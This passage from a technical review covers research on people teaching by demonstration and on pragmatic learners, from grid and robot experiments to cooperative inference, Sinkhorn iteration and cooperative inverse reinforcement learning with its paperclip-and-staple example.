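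The belief-planning model also fitted significantly better than the ordinary planner for people who were not teaching. The gain was small, about 4.5 per person compared with 32 for the teachers, and chance alone would give 3. Perhaps a few people demonstrate a little even when nobody has asked them to, or the model's extra settings may have picked up something unrelated to teaching, such as a liking for jumps.

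### What a learner gains

Ho and colleagues tested whether people's teaching would help a machine by giving the routes from the coloured grid to a standard IRL algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL. The algorithm searches for the tile values that make the observed routes most probable for somebody pursuing reward. It is therefore a literal learner, but unlike the model, it isn't limited to eight candidate rewards.

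The algorithm recovered the true values more accurately from the routes of people who were teaching than from the routes of people who were only doing the task. Ho and colleagues found the same difference when they used routes generated from the two models.

Demonstrations meant to teach could help a literal learner. When somebody takes the shortest safe route, the algorithm can't tell whether she avoided purple because it is dangerous or because it wasn't on her way. A teacher who deliberately walks across the safe colours removes much of that doubt. The teaching model assumes a literal learner, so people who teach roughly as it predicts produce demonstrations that suit one.

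In the jumper experiment, Ho and colleagues showed people's routes to simulated learners. A literal learner's final belief in the truth was about 8 percentage points higher after watching a teacher than after watching someone who was only doing the task, and a pragmatic learner's was about 11 points higher. Human observers also learned more from the teachers.

### Teachers who simply play well

In the experiments so far, people told to teach behaved differently from people told to do the task. *Show or Tell?* by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), which shares an author with both papers above, provides the main evidence against expecting this difference in general.

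In their game, a learner controls a robot character that has eight seconds to collect objects. The twenty objects are in clusters of five, and the learner has time to visit only one cluster. Each object is worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles add points, squares subtract them, and triangles are worth zero. Colour determines how many points a circle adds or a square subtracts. The learner sees the shapes and colours but not the values, and has to work out the rule over ten rounds.

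After each round except the last, a teacher who could see the values could help the learner. Some teachers could only demonstrate, by replaying the round while the learner watched, and others could only type messages. In each group, some teachers also saw the shapes and colours on the learner's screen, while the rest saw only the values. Sumers and colleagues analysed 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone.

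The demonstrators had a strong incentive to teach. Both players knew that the demonstrator's own score in the replay didn't count, and the pair's bonus depended only on how well the learner did. A teacher could have picked up a single object and stopped, so that the on-screen score showed its value, or collected a square to show that squares are bad. In the belief-planning model, a teacher whose own reward doesn't count should act only to inform the learner.

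Most of the 83 demonstrators just played for the highest score. Their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of solo players who saw the values and had nobody to teach. Sumers and colleagues found no clear strategy in the rounds where demonstrators scored less than they could have, either. These people behaved like literal humans, although they knew that somebody was trying to learn from them and would be paid for succeeding.

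There are several possible reasons why they did not teach as people did on the coloured grid. Eight seconds leaves little time to compose a message out of movements. Playing well may also have seemed informative enough, since the learner can infer a good deal about what is valuable from seeing someone head for the best cluster, whereas the shortest route across the coloured grid can avoid colours altogether. The comparison could also miss some teaching, because a teacher who collected the same objects in a more revealing order would get the same score. Sumers and colleagues did not test any of these explanations, but their result shows that a reason to teach and an audience are not enough to make people produce the demonstrations that a model of teaching predicts.

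The learners benefited all the same. The table gives the average total score of the pairs.

| | Teacher also sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |
| Typed messages | 100 | 59 |

People who played alone averaged 59 when they saw only shapes and colours, and 168 when they saw the values. Watching someone play well raised a learner's score by about 40 points, even though the player had done nothing special to be understood. So a learner's improvement after a demonstration doesn't by itself show that the demonstrator was teaching in the pedagogic sense. Testing for that requires comparing the demonstration with ordinary behaviour in the same task, as was done on the coloured grid.

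Demonstration worked about equally well whether or not the teacher knew what was on the learner's screen, but language worked less well when the teacher didn't. With a shared view, teachers wrote rules about colours and shapes, and terms for these made up about a quarter of the words that Sumers and colleagues counted. Without it, they wrote about places and numbers instead, in messages such as "top left corner is the best", which were useless once the objects had moved. The learners who got these messages did no better than people with no teacher.

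When the teacher did know what the learner saw, language could convey the value of a particular combination of colour and shape, which demonstration could not. Sumers and colleagues used each learner's last three rounds to estimate how much weight he gave to each shape, colour and combination. Learners who had watched demonstrations put more weight on circles in general than those who had read messages. But only learners whose teachers could write about colours and shapes gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, pink circles (yellow ones in half of the games). A teacher can write which features matter and how much each object is worth, but a demonstration can leave both unclear. If she picks up a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether she wanted it because it was pink, because it was a circle, or both. If she collects three circles for 18 points, he can't tell that two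 were worth 8 each and the third only 2.

Messages were incomplete too, since many teachers named the best kind of object straight away but mentioned late, or never, that triangles were worthless. Sumers and colleagues suggest that playing well is easy for the teacher but leaves the learner to figure out the reasons, whereas a good explanation requires the teacher to figure out what the learner is missing.

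### When the learner is a robot

The teachers in all of these experiments believed they were teaching another person, and they might treat a machine differently. Attempting a risky jump to show that a tile is strong makes sense only if the watcher thinks about the teacher's intentions, and a person may doubt that a robot does. The cleanest test would be to give people the same task and tell half of them that the learner is a robot.

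*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reports a small pilot in which 12 people prepared meals with two virtual robots that were trying to learn from them. There were three ingredients and two turns, and the robot moved first in each turn. Only the person knew which recipe to make, out of two to five possibilities. She could not finish the meal without the robot's help, so she had to add something useful to the meal and reveal the recipe at the same time.

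One robot was a pragmatic learner, trained on the solution to a game in which human and robot earn the same reward, and the other was a literal learner. The experimenters described the pragmatic robot to participants as a "student" that expected to be taught, and the literal one as an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as best they could.

People did about equally well with both robots when they had two, three or four recipes to choose from. With five, they made the right meal significantly more often with the pragmatic robot. Across all the problems, its advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 people preferred the pragmatic robot.

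Malik and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that people teach robots. The evidence is indirect, though, because they report how often the meals came out right but not how often people chose the ingredient most informative to the robot. The direct evidence is what participants said afterwards. Many described behaving in much the same way with both robots, and one said she had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If those accounts are accurate, people taught even the robot they believed was not expecting to be taught.

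That result would be important if it held up, but the pilot is much too small to establish it. The comparison with five recipes uses only twelve meals per robot. Ten of the participants had a technical background, which may have helped them guess how each robot worked. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary, although their discussion of it later refers to "strong evidence". They also suspect that a two-turn task makes teaching unusually easy.

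People can also teach a physical robot in more ways than a grid or a menu of ingredients allows. *Communicating through Acting* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about how observers recognise mime, cites several earlier studies in which people exaggerated their movements to communicate or teach. People may not do the same when steering a robot's arm, and recent robotics studies tend to ask them to exaggerate rather than observe whether they do so unprompted.

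In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for instance, people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug of coffee across a table. The robot was supposed to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and to stay away from electronics and people. The experimenter told participants that the robot was bad at this, and asked each of them for the most specific demonstration they could give of "just what the robot doesn't understand". This amounts to telling them to be pedagogic humans, which is a sensible way to get useful data but can't show what people would have done without the instruction. The grid experiments have the same limitation, because their teachers were told to teach and promised payment for it, while someone using a new robot at home may have neither the instruction nor the payment.

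People who mean to teach may not be good at it. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) treats choosing demonstrations as a skill that the robot can help a person learn. Participants use a joystick to teach a robot to push an object past an obstacle, once before the robot guides them and once after. They then teach it a related task without guidance. The researchers judge the teaching by training a policy on each set of demonstrations and measuring how often the policy succeeds.

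In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance based on machine teaching, the study of optimal examples described in the previous section, and limited them to eight demonstrations of a movement skill. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill the novices had practised teaching and by 70% on skills they had not. The improvement on unpractised skills suggests that they had learned something about teaching in general. Gains this large also mean that their untrained demonstrations were far from the best available, so a robot that assumed an optimal teacher would have been wrong about most of these people before the training.

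## How a learner that expects teaching draws its conclusions

A robot doesn't have to assume that people teach well in order to learn more from them than a literal learner does. It needs an estimate of how likely a teacher is to choose each demonstration, and that estimate can allow for mediocre teaching. A pragmatic learner puts the estimate into Bayes' rule, where a literal learner has a model of someone doing the task:

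P(r | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | r) × P(r)

Both learners see the same walk and start from the same prior, so any difference between their conclusions comes from what they assume about the walker.

### What she could have shown

In the grass example without errors, a literal learner's belief that grass is allowed falls to ⅓ after a walk on the pavement. The teacher with α = 1, who expects a literal learner, takes the pavement with probability ¼ if grass is allowed, and always if it is forbidden. A learner that expects this teacher concludes

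P(allowed | pavement) = (¼ × ½) / (¼ × ½ + 1 × ½) = ⅛ / ⅝ = 1/5.

The teacher may in turn expect this pragmatic learner. If grass is allowed, she knows that the learner will believe the truth with probability 1 after a crossing and 1/5 after a walk on the pavement. She now crosses with probability 1 / (1 + 1/5) = 5/6 and takes the pavement with probability 1/6. A learner that expects her to reason like this concludes

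P(allowed | pavement) = (1/6 × ½) / (1/6 × ½ + 1 × ½) = 1/7.

One more round gives 1/9. A crossing still makes the learner certain at every level, because in this version nobody steps on forbidden grass.

A literal learner has to see two walks on the pavement before its belief that grass is allowed falls to 1/5. The pragmatic learner needs to see only one, because it gives more weight to the walk she didn't take. If grass were allowed, a teacher would probably have crossed it, so the fact that she stayed off it is evidence that it isn't allowed. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) describes the same reasoning for two concepts and two examples, where one example fits both concepts and the other fits only one. The learner takes the example that fits both to mean the concept that the other example doesn't fit.

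The belief falls further when the learner expects a better teacher. At α = 2, a single walk on the pavement lowers it to 1/11. If the learner expects a teacher who never misses a chance to cross, the same walk lowers it to 0.

A learner that correctly expects a teacher can still do worse in some cases than one that doesn't. Suppose the person is the teacher with α = 1 who expects a literal learner. If grass is forbidden, a literal learner gives the truth a probability of 2/3 after watching her, and a pragmatic learner gives it 4/5. If grass is allowed, the literal learner does slightly better on average, 5/6 against 4/5, because she still takes the pavement a quarter of the time and the pragmatic learner treats that as stronger evidence that grass is forbidden. Averaged over both cases, the pragmatic learner does better, with 0.80 against 0.75.

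The gain can be larger when there are more hypotheses to tell apart. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) consider a learner that has to find a cut-off at 1, 2 or 3 on a line, where every position from the cut-off upwards is a "yes". In one version, the teacher can show only a "no" at 0 and a single "yes" at 1, 2 or 3. A "yes" at 3 fits all three cut-offs, a "yes" at 2 fits two of them, and a "yes" at 1 fits one. Even with the best possible teacher, a literal learner's belief in the correct cut-off is 1 when the cut-off is 1, ½ when it is 2 and ⅓ when it is 3, an average of 0.61. A learner that reasons about the teacher can do better by inferring that a "yes" at 3 means the cut-off is 3, because the teacher would have put the "yes" at 1 or 2 if the cut-off were there. If both teacher and learner carry this reasoning through, the learner gets all three cut-offs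 right.

### When the teacher can make mistakes

Errors change the results differently for the two models of teaching. The table shows how strongly the learner believes that grass is allowed, using the version of the grass example in which a step on forbidden grass loses the person 2 points and the temperature is 1.

| Whom the learner expects | After grass | After pavement |
|---|---|---|
| A literal human | 0.81 | 0.36 |
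| A teacher who picks whole demonstrations, α = 1 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| A teacher who plans over the learner's beliefs, κ = 3 | 0.96 | 0.18 |

A learner that expects the teacher with α = 1 is *less* sure than a literal learner that the grass is allowed after seeing her on it. That teacher steps on forbidden grass 23% of the time, so her crossing is weaker evidence. The teacher who plans over beliefs rarely steps on forbidden grass, so both of her possible actions are clearer evidence of whether it is allowed.

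Ho and colleagues base their pragmatic learner on a model of the second kind of teacher. The learner can jointly infer what the person wants from the task and what she wants the learner to believe.

### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, give a way to find where the sequence 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, 1/9 ends. They treat the teacher's and learner's rules as a pair of equations, each of which depends on the solution to the other. The teacher's rule is the one that Ho and colleagues adapted for whole demonstrations, except that the learner in it is now pragmatic. One way to solve the equations is to guess how the teacher chooses, work out what the learner should believe, recompute the teacher's choices from those beliefs, and repeat until nothing changes. At the resulting fixed point, the teacher chooses well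 for this learner and the learner interprets her correctly. Like Ho and colleagues, Shafto and his coauthors leave open how people reach that point.

Yang and colleagues showed that with α = 1 and equal priors, the whole procedure amounts to rescaling the table of the literal human's choices. The table has a row for each hypothesis about the grass and a column for each action.

1. Divide every entry by the total of its column. The columns now hold the learner's beliefs after each action.
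2. Divide every entry by the total of its row. The rows now hold the teacher's choices under each hypothesis.
3. Repeat.

Mathematicians call this Sinkhorn iteration and had studied it since the 1960s for quite different purposes. On the lawn it goes like this:

| Round | She takes the pavement although grass is allowed | The learner then believes grass is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human and learner | 1/2 | 1/3 |
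| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/9 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 |

In the limit, she crosses the grass whenever it is allowed, so if she takes the pavement, the learner concludes that the grass is forbidden. Yang and colleagues work through a table of the same form, but their starting table records only which actions are possible under each hypothesis. The corresponding belief then runs 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, also approaching 0.

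The belief shrinks slowly. After n rounds it is 1/(2n + 3), so it first drops below 1% after 49 rounds. Most researchers stop much earlier. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) classes machine teaching and the standard model of pragmatic language as approaches that take a single step, and Shafto's and Yang's as approaches that follow the recursion to its limit. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) stops early on purpose. It trains an artificial student on random examples that fit the concept, then trains a teacher for that student. The student never learns to take the teacher into account.

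Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) warn in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that such shortcuts are often far from the best the two sides could do. When the teacher and learner on the lawn stop after one round, the truth gets an average probability of 0.8, compared with 1 in the limit. Ho and colleagues, however, think the first few levels give models of this kind most of their power to predict people's behaviour. Both claims can be true, because people may not teach and learn in the way that would work best.

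### What convergence guarantees

Yang and colleagues proved that the iteration converges for any square table in which each hypothesis can be paired with its own demonstration, one that is possible under that hypothesis. The teacher's and learner's tables then become the same. They also proved that communication becomes perfect exactly when there is only one way to pair them all.

The lawn without errors passes this test. "Forbidden" can only go with the pavement, which leaves the grass for "allowed". Once people sometimes step on forbidden grass by mistake, the opposite pairing is possible too, and some doubt remains however long the two sides reason about each other. How much doubt is easy to work out. Dividing a row or a column by a number doesn't change the ratio

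(allowed, grass) × (forbidden, pavement) / [(allowed, pavement) × (forbidden, grass)].

With a penalty of 2 and a temperature of 1, this ratio is e², or about 7.4. In the limit every row and column adds up to 1, so the table has some number p in two opposite corners and 1 − p in the other two. Then p²/(1 − p)² = e², which gives p ≈ 0.73. The learner therefore assigns a probability of 0.73 to grass being allowed if it sees a crossing, and 0.27 if it sees a walk on the pavement. At α = 1, unlimited mutual reasoning leaves the learner's beliefs close to those from the single round in the table above, which were 0.75 and 0.29.

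The iteration always converges, but the equations alone don't determine where. At α = 1 with equal priors, any table whose rows and columns all add up to 1 is a fixed point, because rescaling leaves it unchanged. In one such table, both actions are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the learner finds out nothing. In another, crossing the grass means that grass is forbidden, which would work as a code if both sides used it.

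Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that their equations generally have several solutions. They get a single one by starting from a teacher who picks examples at random from those that would come up without teaching. In the grass example, the starting point is the literal human. She never steps on forbidden grass, so the entry for that choice starts at zero and stays there, and the reversed code cannot arise.

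So the recursion does let a teacher and a learner reach something like a code without agreeing on one beforehand, provided that they start from the same table. This is a real requirement. A person and a robot that picture ordinary behaviour differently will each settle on a convention, but perhaps not on the same one. (Games that last for many steps can have competing conventions of their own, which the section on computing joint behaviour takes up.)

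Wang and colleagues proved that when the two sides' starting tables and priors get closer together, their final tables do too, provided the final tables exist. But the proof doesn't establish how close the starting tables and priors need to be. Suppose the person reasons from a table in which nobody ever steps on forbidden grass, and the robot from one in which people do so 1% of the time. After she walks on the pavement, she expects the robot to assign a 0% probability to grass being allowed, but it assigns 9%. The difference has grown from one percentage point to nine because the starting entry was so close to zero.

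### Whether people interpret demonstrations this way

Shafto and colleagues tested their model with a game in which a learner sees two points inside a hidden rectangle and has to draw the rectangle. A teacher should put the points in opposite corners, so a learner that expects a teacher should draw the tightest rectangle around them. Most of the students who played the teacher did use the corners. The 44 students who played the learner after reading that a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners. Another 29 students, who picked the points themselves and then heard whether each was inside, did not show this tendency.

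People seem to interpret examples differently when they think a teacher chose them. But the experiment can't show whether they learned more, because there was no real teacher and the points came from preset patterns. The two groups also differed in more than their beliefs about the source, since one group had done the choosing itself.

A cleaner test keeps the demonstrations the same and changes only what observers are told about them. Ho and colleagues did this with the 464 routes across the coloured grid, half from people who were teaching and half from people who were only doing the task. They showed the routes to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous. Only some of these participants read that the walker was trying to communicate.

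Observers' odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the route came from a teacher. Reading that the walker meant to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14, which was just statistically significant. An observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 86% of the time with the first factor alone and about 82% with the second alone. Ho and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2018, but that paper is a preliminary version of this work, not an independent replication.

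A teacher's actions therefore seem to matter a good deal more than the observer's beliefs about her. The smaller effect, that of the observer's beliefs, is also harder to interpret. If it came from pragmatic inference, we would expect it mainly on routes from people who were in fact teaching, yet Ho and colleagues found that the effect was not significantly different between the two kinds of route. This doesn't count against the model, because their simulated learners showed the same general pattern as the people did. But the effect could also arise because people watch more closely when they think a walk is meant to tell them something.

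More worryingly, reading that the walker was communicating raised confidence by 3.6 points, about as much as watching an actual teacher did (3.3 points), although it improved accuracy much less.

### A program that expects a teacher

A computer can follow the pragmatic rule exactly, so researchers can measure how much the rule helps it learn from real people's examples. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, did this with regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe patterns in strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits". They asked people to help a friend learn four such patterns, stated in plain English, by giving examples of strings that did or didn't fit, and analysed 39 people's answers.

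People favoured near misses, and often made one by changing a string that fitted, as with 12345 followed by 1234. Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that differed by only a couple of edits and found 3.3 groups per set of examples, fewer than the roughly 5 expected by chance. The first string in a group usually fitted.

They then built a literal learner and a model of a teacher who chooses examples for it but prefers to give few and short ones. They also built a pragmatic learner that expects its examples to come from this teacher. Each learner had to pick the right expression out of three. In the best case, the pragmatic learner gave the right answer a probability of 0.8 where the literal learner gave it 0.25, and it never did noticeably worse than the literal learner.

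That largest gap overstates the pragmatic learner's advantage, because the literal learner's 0.25 is worse than guessing at random among three options. The literal learner's built-in preference for short expressions may have caused this. At α = 1, the value Shafto and colleagues use throughout, the pragmatic learner had no advantage. Ouyang and Frank suggest that real teachers may choose examples more carefully than α = 1 implies. The hardest part of the problem is considering every set of examples a teacher could have given instead, and their test included only sets that people had produced. About 7% of the labels were wrong, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that such errors do more harm to a learner that assumes every example is meant to help.

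### What a taught learner stops looking for

A learner that draws conclusions from what a teacher left out will be wrong if the teacher left it out for some other reason. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) looked for this effect in 85 preschool children at a science museum. They built a toy from coloured pipes with four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, and other parts lit up, played notes or held a mirror.

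Pragmatic inference predicts that a child will conclude more from a teacher's demonstration than from watching someone try things at random. If somebody tries parts of a toy at random and one of them squeaks, a watching child learns nothing about the untried parts. But a teacher who knows the toy should show everything it does, so if she shows only the squeak, the child has reason to think the toy does nothing else.

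The taught group heard "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and saw the experimenter pull the tube. A second group heard and saw the same, but she then broke off, saying she had to go and write something down. For a third group, she pretended to find the toy and set off the squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy by themselves for as long as they liked.

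| | Taught | Interrupted | By accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent playing | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Different kinds of action | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Share of the time spent on the squeaker | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.38 | – |
| Other functions discovered, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The taught children explored less and found fewer of the other functions. The interrupted group is the most telling comparison because those children had the same friendly introduction and saw the same action, but their teacher hadn't finished. A child who reasons about what a teacher leaves out should treat the two cases differently. However, the statistical tests compare the taught group with all the other groups combined, so they don't establish that it differed from the interrupted group alone.

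In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing her teach another adult. Bonawitz and colleagues had predicted this. A good teacher fits the lesson to what her pupil already knows. Another child probably knows about as much as the listener, whereas an adult may not need to be shown everything.

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, dispute the broader conclusion that teaching and exploring work against each other. When an adult gave preschoolers the usual signals of teaching but let them discover for themselves how a toy worked, the children explored no less freely afterwards. This fits the pragmatic account rather well, because when an adult demonstrates nothing, the child cannot infer anything from what a demonstration left out.

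The children in the museum reasoned well enough, but they relied on the experimenter to show them everything that mattered, and she had deliberately left something out. A robot that expects teaching is in the same position when someone shows it only the part of a job they have time for.

### Artificial teachers and learners

When the teacher and the learner are both programs, researchers can switch deliberate teaching and the learner's interpretation of it on and off separately. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, did this with two simulated robot arms that move three blocks on a table. There are 35 possible goals, and one movement can achieve several of them. Suppose the red and green blocks lie together, the blue one lies apart, and the goal is to have blue next to green. If the teacher moves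 the blue block over, it ends up next to red as well, and the learner can't tell which result was the goal. Moving the green block to the blue one avoids this ambiguity.

The ordinary teacher in this experiment learns by trial and error to achieve every goal. The pedagogical teacher gets an extra reward whenever it could have guessed its own goal from its movements. In situations chosen for their ambiguity, the ordinary teacher's demonstrations failed to distinguish two goals 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher's.

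The learner guesses the goal of each demonstration by working out which goal would have made its own policy act the same way. It receives feedback on whether the guess was right, trains on the demonstrations whose goals it guessed correctly, and practises. The "pragmatic" version, like the pedagogical teacher, also gets extra reward for movements from which it could guess its own goal. The table shows the results with 100 demonstrations per goal.

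| Teacher | Learner | Guesses the teacher's goal | Achieves goals itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 31% | 50% |
| Ordinary | "Pragmatic" | 61% | 85% |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 50% | 63% |
| Pedagogical | "Pragmatic" | 69% | 89% |

The best pair combines both changes. Its advantage over the ordinary pair shrinks with 1,000 demonstrations per goal. It then guesses 85% of goals correctly, compared with 75% for the ordinary pair, and achieves 97% of goals, compared with 93%. Teaching helps most when there are few demonstrations, which is also when people would most like a robot to learn.

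The experiment is weaker evidence for pragmatic inference than the paper's title suggests. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note in their conclusion that the learner has no model of the teacher. It doesn't expect to be taught, and it can't reason about what the teacher might have shown instead. It has only learned to act in more distinctive ways, which presumably makes it easier to match somebody else's movements to a goal. The results at 100 demonstrations fit this reading. A learner that benefited from expecting to be taught should gain more with the pedagogical teacher, but the extra reward improved this learner's guesses by 30 percentage points with the ordinary teacher and 20 with the pedagogical one. At 1,000 demonstrations the gains were about 1 point with the ordinary teacher and 5 with the pedagogical one, which is at least compatible with pragmatic inference.

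*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the robot a model of a teaching human and identifies when this helps. In its example, a version of Tetris, the human and robot place blocks to complete one of two shapes, and the robot has to work out which. After one particular human move, a literal robot's confidence in the right shape can't exceed a certain limit, however rational the human is. Similarly, a single walk on the pavement can't make the literal learner in the lawn example more than ⅔ sure that grass is forbidden, even though the walker never errs. The pragmatic robot's confidence has no such limit and approaches certainty as the human's errors become rarer. The robot then completes the right shape even if it initially gave that shape a probability below ⅓.

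This works only if what a teaching human would do for one goal is strictly worse, under every other goal, than something else she could do. On a dry lawn, keeping to the pavement meets this condition, because a teacher who may cross the grass does better by crossing. If the lawn is so muddy that crossing it would be worse for her than failing to teach the lesson, she keeps to the pavement whether or not grass is allowed. A learner that knows about the mud then learns nothing from her path about whether grass is allowed.

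## Why a shared reward gives the human a reason to teach

In Ho and colleagues' model, the teacher plans over the learner's beliefs, and she teaches because her reward includes a bonus for teaching, weighted by κ. The model doesn't determine how large that bonus should be. But a person often has a reason to teach a robot without any bonus, because the robot will later act on what it has learned and the results will affect her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this as a game in which neither player gets a reward for teaching or learning, but the human's best policy can still involve teaching.

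### The game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a common-payoff game, which means that all players receive the same payoff. It has two players, a human and a robot, and it extends the Markov decision process with a second set of actions and a hidden reward. It consists of:

- a set of world states S, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
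- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, each of which describes something the human might want;
- a reward function R, which gives the payoff to both players for a state and a pair of actions, and depends on θ;
- a probability distribution P₀ over starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
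- a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ, which stays fixed throughout. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state and choose their actions, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. The human's policy can depend on θ and on the states and actions so far. The robot's policy can depend only on those states and actions, so it has to learn about θ from what the human does.

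The robot's one fixed aim is to earn as much reward for the human as it can. This avoids a mistake in some uses of IRL, where the robot infers a person's reward function and then adopts it as its own. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on risks from AI, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. A robot that plays the CIRL game well would make the person's coffee while she washes her face.

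The human is also a player, which matters more for teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast CIRL with a 2014 model of assistance by Fern and others, in which the human is part of the robot's environment. There, she follows a fixed rule whatever the robot learns from her, so the model can't represent a reason to teach. In CIRL, she can choose her actions with the robot's response in mind.

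Researchers now usually call CIRL and its relatives assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the idea to a much larger task, in which an assistant that doesn't know the plan helps a person build a structure in Minecraft.

### Where the incentive comes from

Each of the human's actions earns some reward at once and also changes the robot's belief, which affects what the robot does later. Because she receives the later reward as well, she should count both effects:

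value of an action = reward now + expected later reward, given how the robot will respond to what it saw

A literal human leaves the robot's response out of this sum. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) treat the tension between earning reward and conveying information as central to the problem.

In the lawn example, suppose the robot makes ten deliveries by itself after the person's walk, and the lawn is a short cut for it. Each crossing earns 1 point if grass is allowed and loses 2 if it isn't, while a trip along the pavement earns nothing. The robot should therefore cross only if it assigns a probability above ⅔ to grass being allowed. In the version without errors, a literal learner assigns ⅓ after seeing her on the pavement, so it takes the pavement on all ten trips. After seeing her on the grass, it assigns 1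 and crosses every time. If grass is allowed, her crossing therefore adds 10 points through the robot's deliveries, and she should cross unless her dislike of the mud outweighs those points.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to raise the robot's belief only if the increase changes what the robot does, whereas a bonus for the belief itself would reward her for any increase. Suppose the robot lost just 0.1 points for crossing forbidden grass. It would then cross whenever it believed the probability that crossing was allowed was above 1/11. It would take the short cut even after seeing her on the pavement, so she would gain nothing by walking through mud to show that crossing is allowed.

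The incentive can also disappear when the robot badly needs to be taught. In the block-building example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, two blocks are already in place, and the human and robot add one each. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. One shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape, but a literal robot initially gives it a probability below ⅓. If she adds a block at the side, the robot still considers the second shape more likely and puts its block on top. If she adds hers on top, the robot puts its block at the side. Both moves end with one correct block and one wrong one, so she has no reason to prefer the more informative move.

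The paper restores the incentive by assuming the human expects the robot to make occasional mistakes. A block at the side then makes the response she wants slightly more likely, and a perfectly rational human will act on even a small advantage. The pragmatic robot relies on that slight preference.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-phase version of the game to show that the incentive can change what a skilled person does. The robot watches the human in the learning phase and acts alone in the deployment phase. In their example, the human and the robot make office supplies, and each phase is a single action.

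The human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. At first, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below ½ and two paperclips if it is above ½. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly ½, when each of the three choices is worth 1 point.

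The next step is to find the robot's best response, the policy that earns the most reward against a fixed policy of the other player. Once the robot is working alone, it will learn nothing more about θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should then act as if θ equalled its average under the robot's belief. If the robot has seen an expert make two staples, it believes that θ lies between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼. It expects 90 staples to be worth 67.5 points and 50 of each item to be worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. Similarly, if it has seen the expert make two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it has seen one of each, it concludes that θ is ½. Then 90 items of one kind are worth 45 points and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 50 of each.

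Now let the human take these responses into account. The table gives the total reward from both phases.

| She makes | The robot then makes | Total | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, the expert makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 points and one of each is worth only 1. But the robot then produces 90 staples, worth 45.9 points, instead of a mixture worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 points now and gains 4.1 later.

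She should make one of each whenever 51 is the largest of the three totals. It exceeds 92(1 − θ) when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446, and it exceeds 92θ when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. So she makes one of each for about 11% of the possible values of θ, while the expert does so at only one value.

If the robot knew θ, it would make the mixture for values between 4/9 and 5/9, a very slightly wider range. Between 4/9 and 41/92, the mixture would be better than 90 staples, but by less than she would lose by asking for it.

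Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, writes this derivation out as the proof of a general statement. If π_E is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to π, then in some games

br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E.

Even when the robot expects the human to act like an expert and responds as well as possible to expert behavior, the human can do better by acting differently.

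The robot doesn't have to realise that she is teaching for this to work. A robot that expects her new policy will conclude from one of each that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, instead of exactly ½. The average is ½ either way, so it makes the same mixture, and its responses to her other two choices don't change either. Neither player can now gain by changing policy alone, a situation that Hadfield-Menell calls a pedagogic equilibrium. (He also proves that some games have equilibria that earn less than another pair of policies would.)

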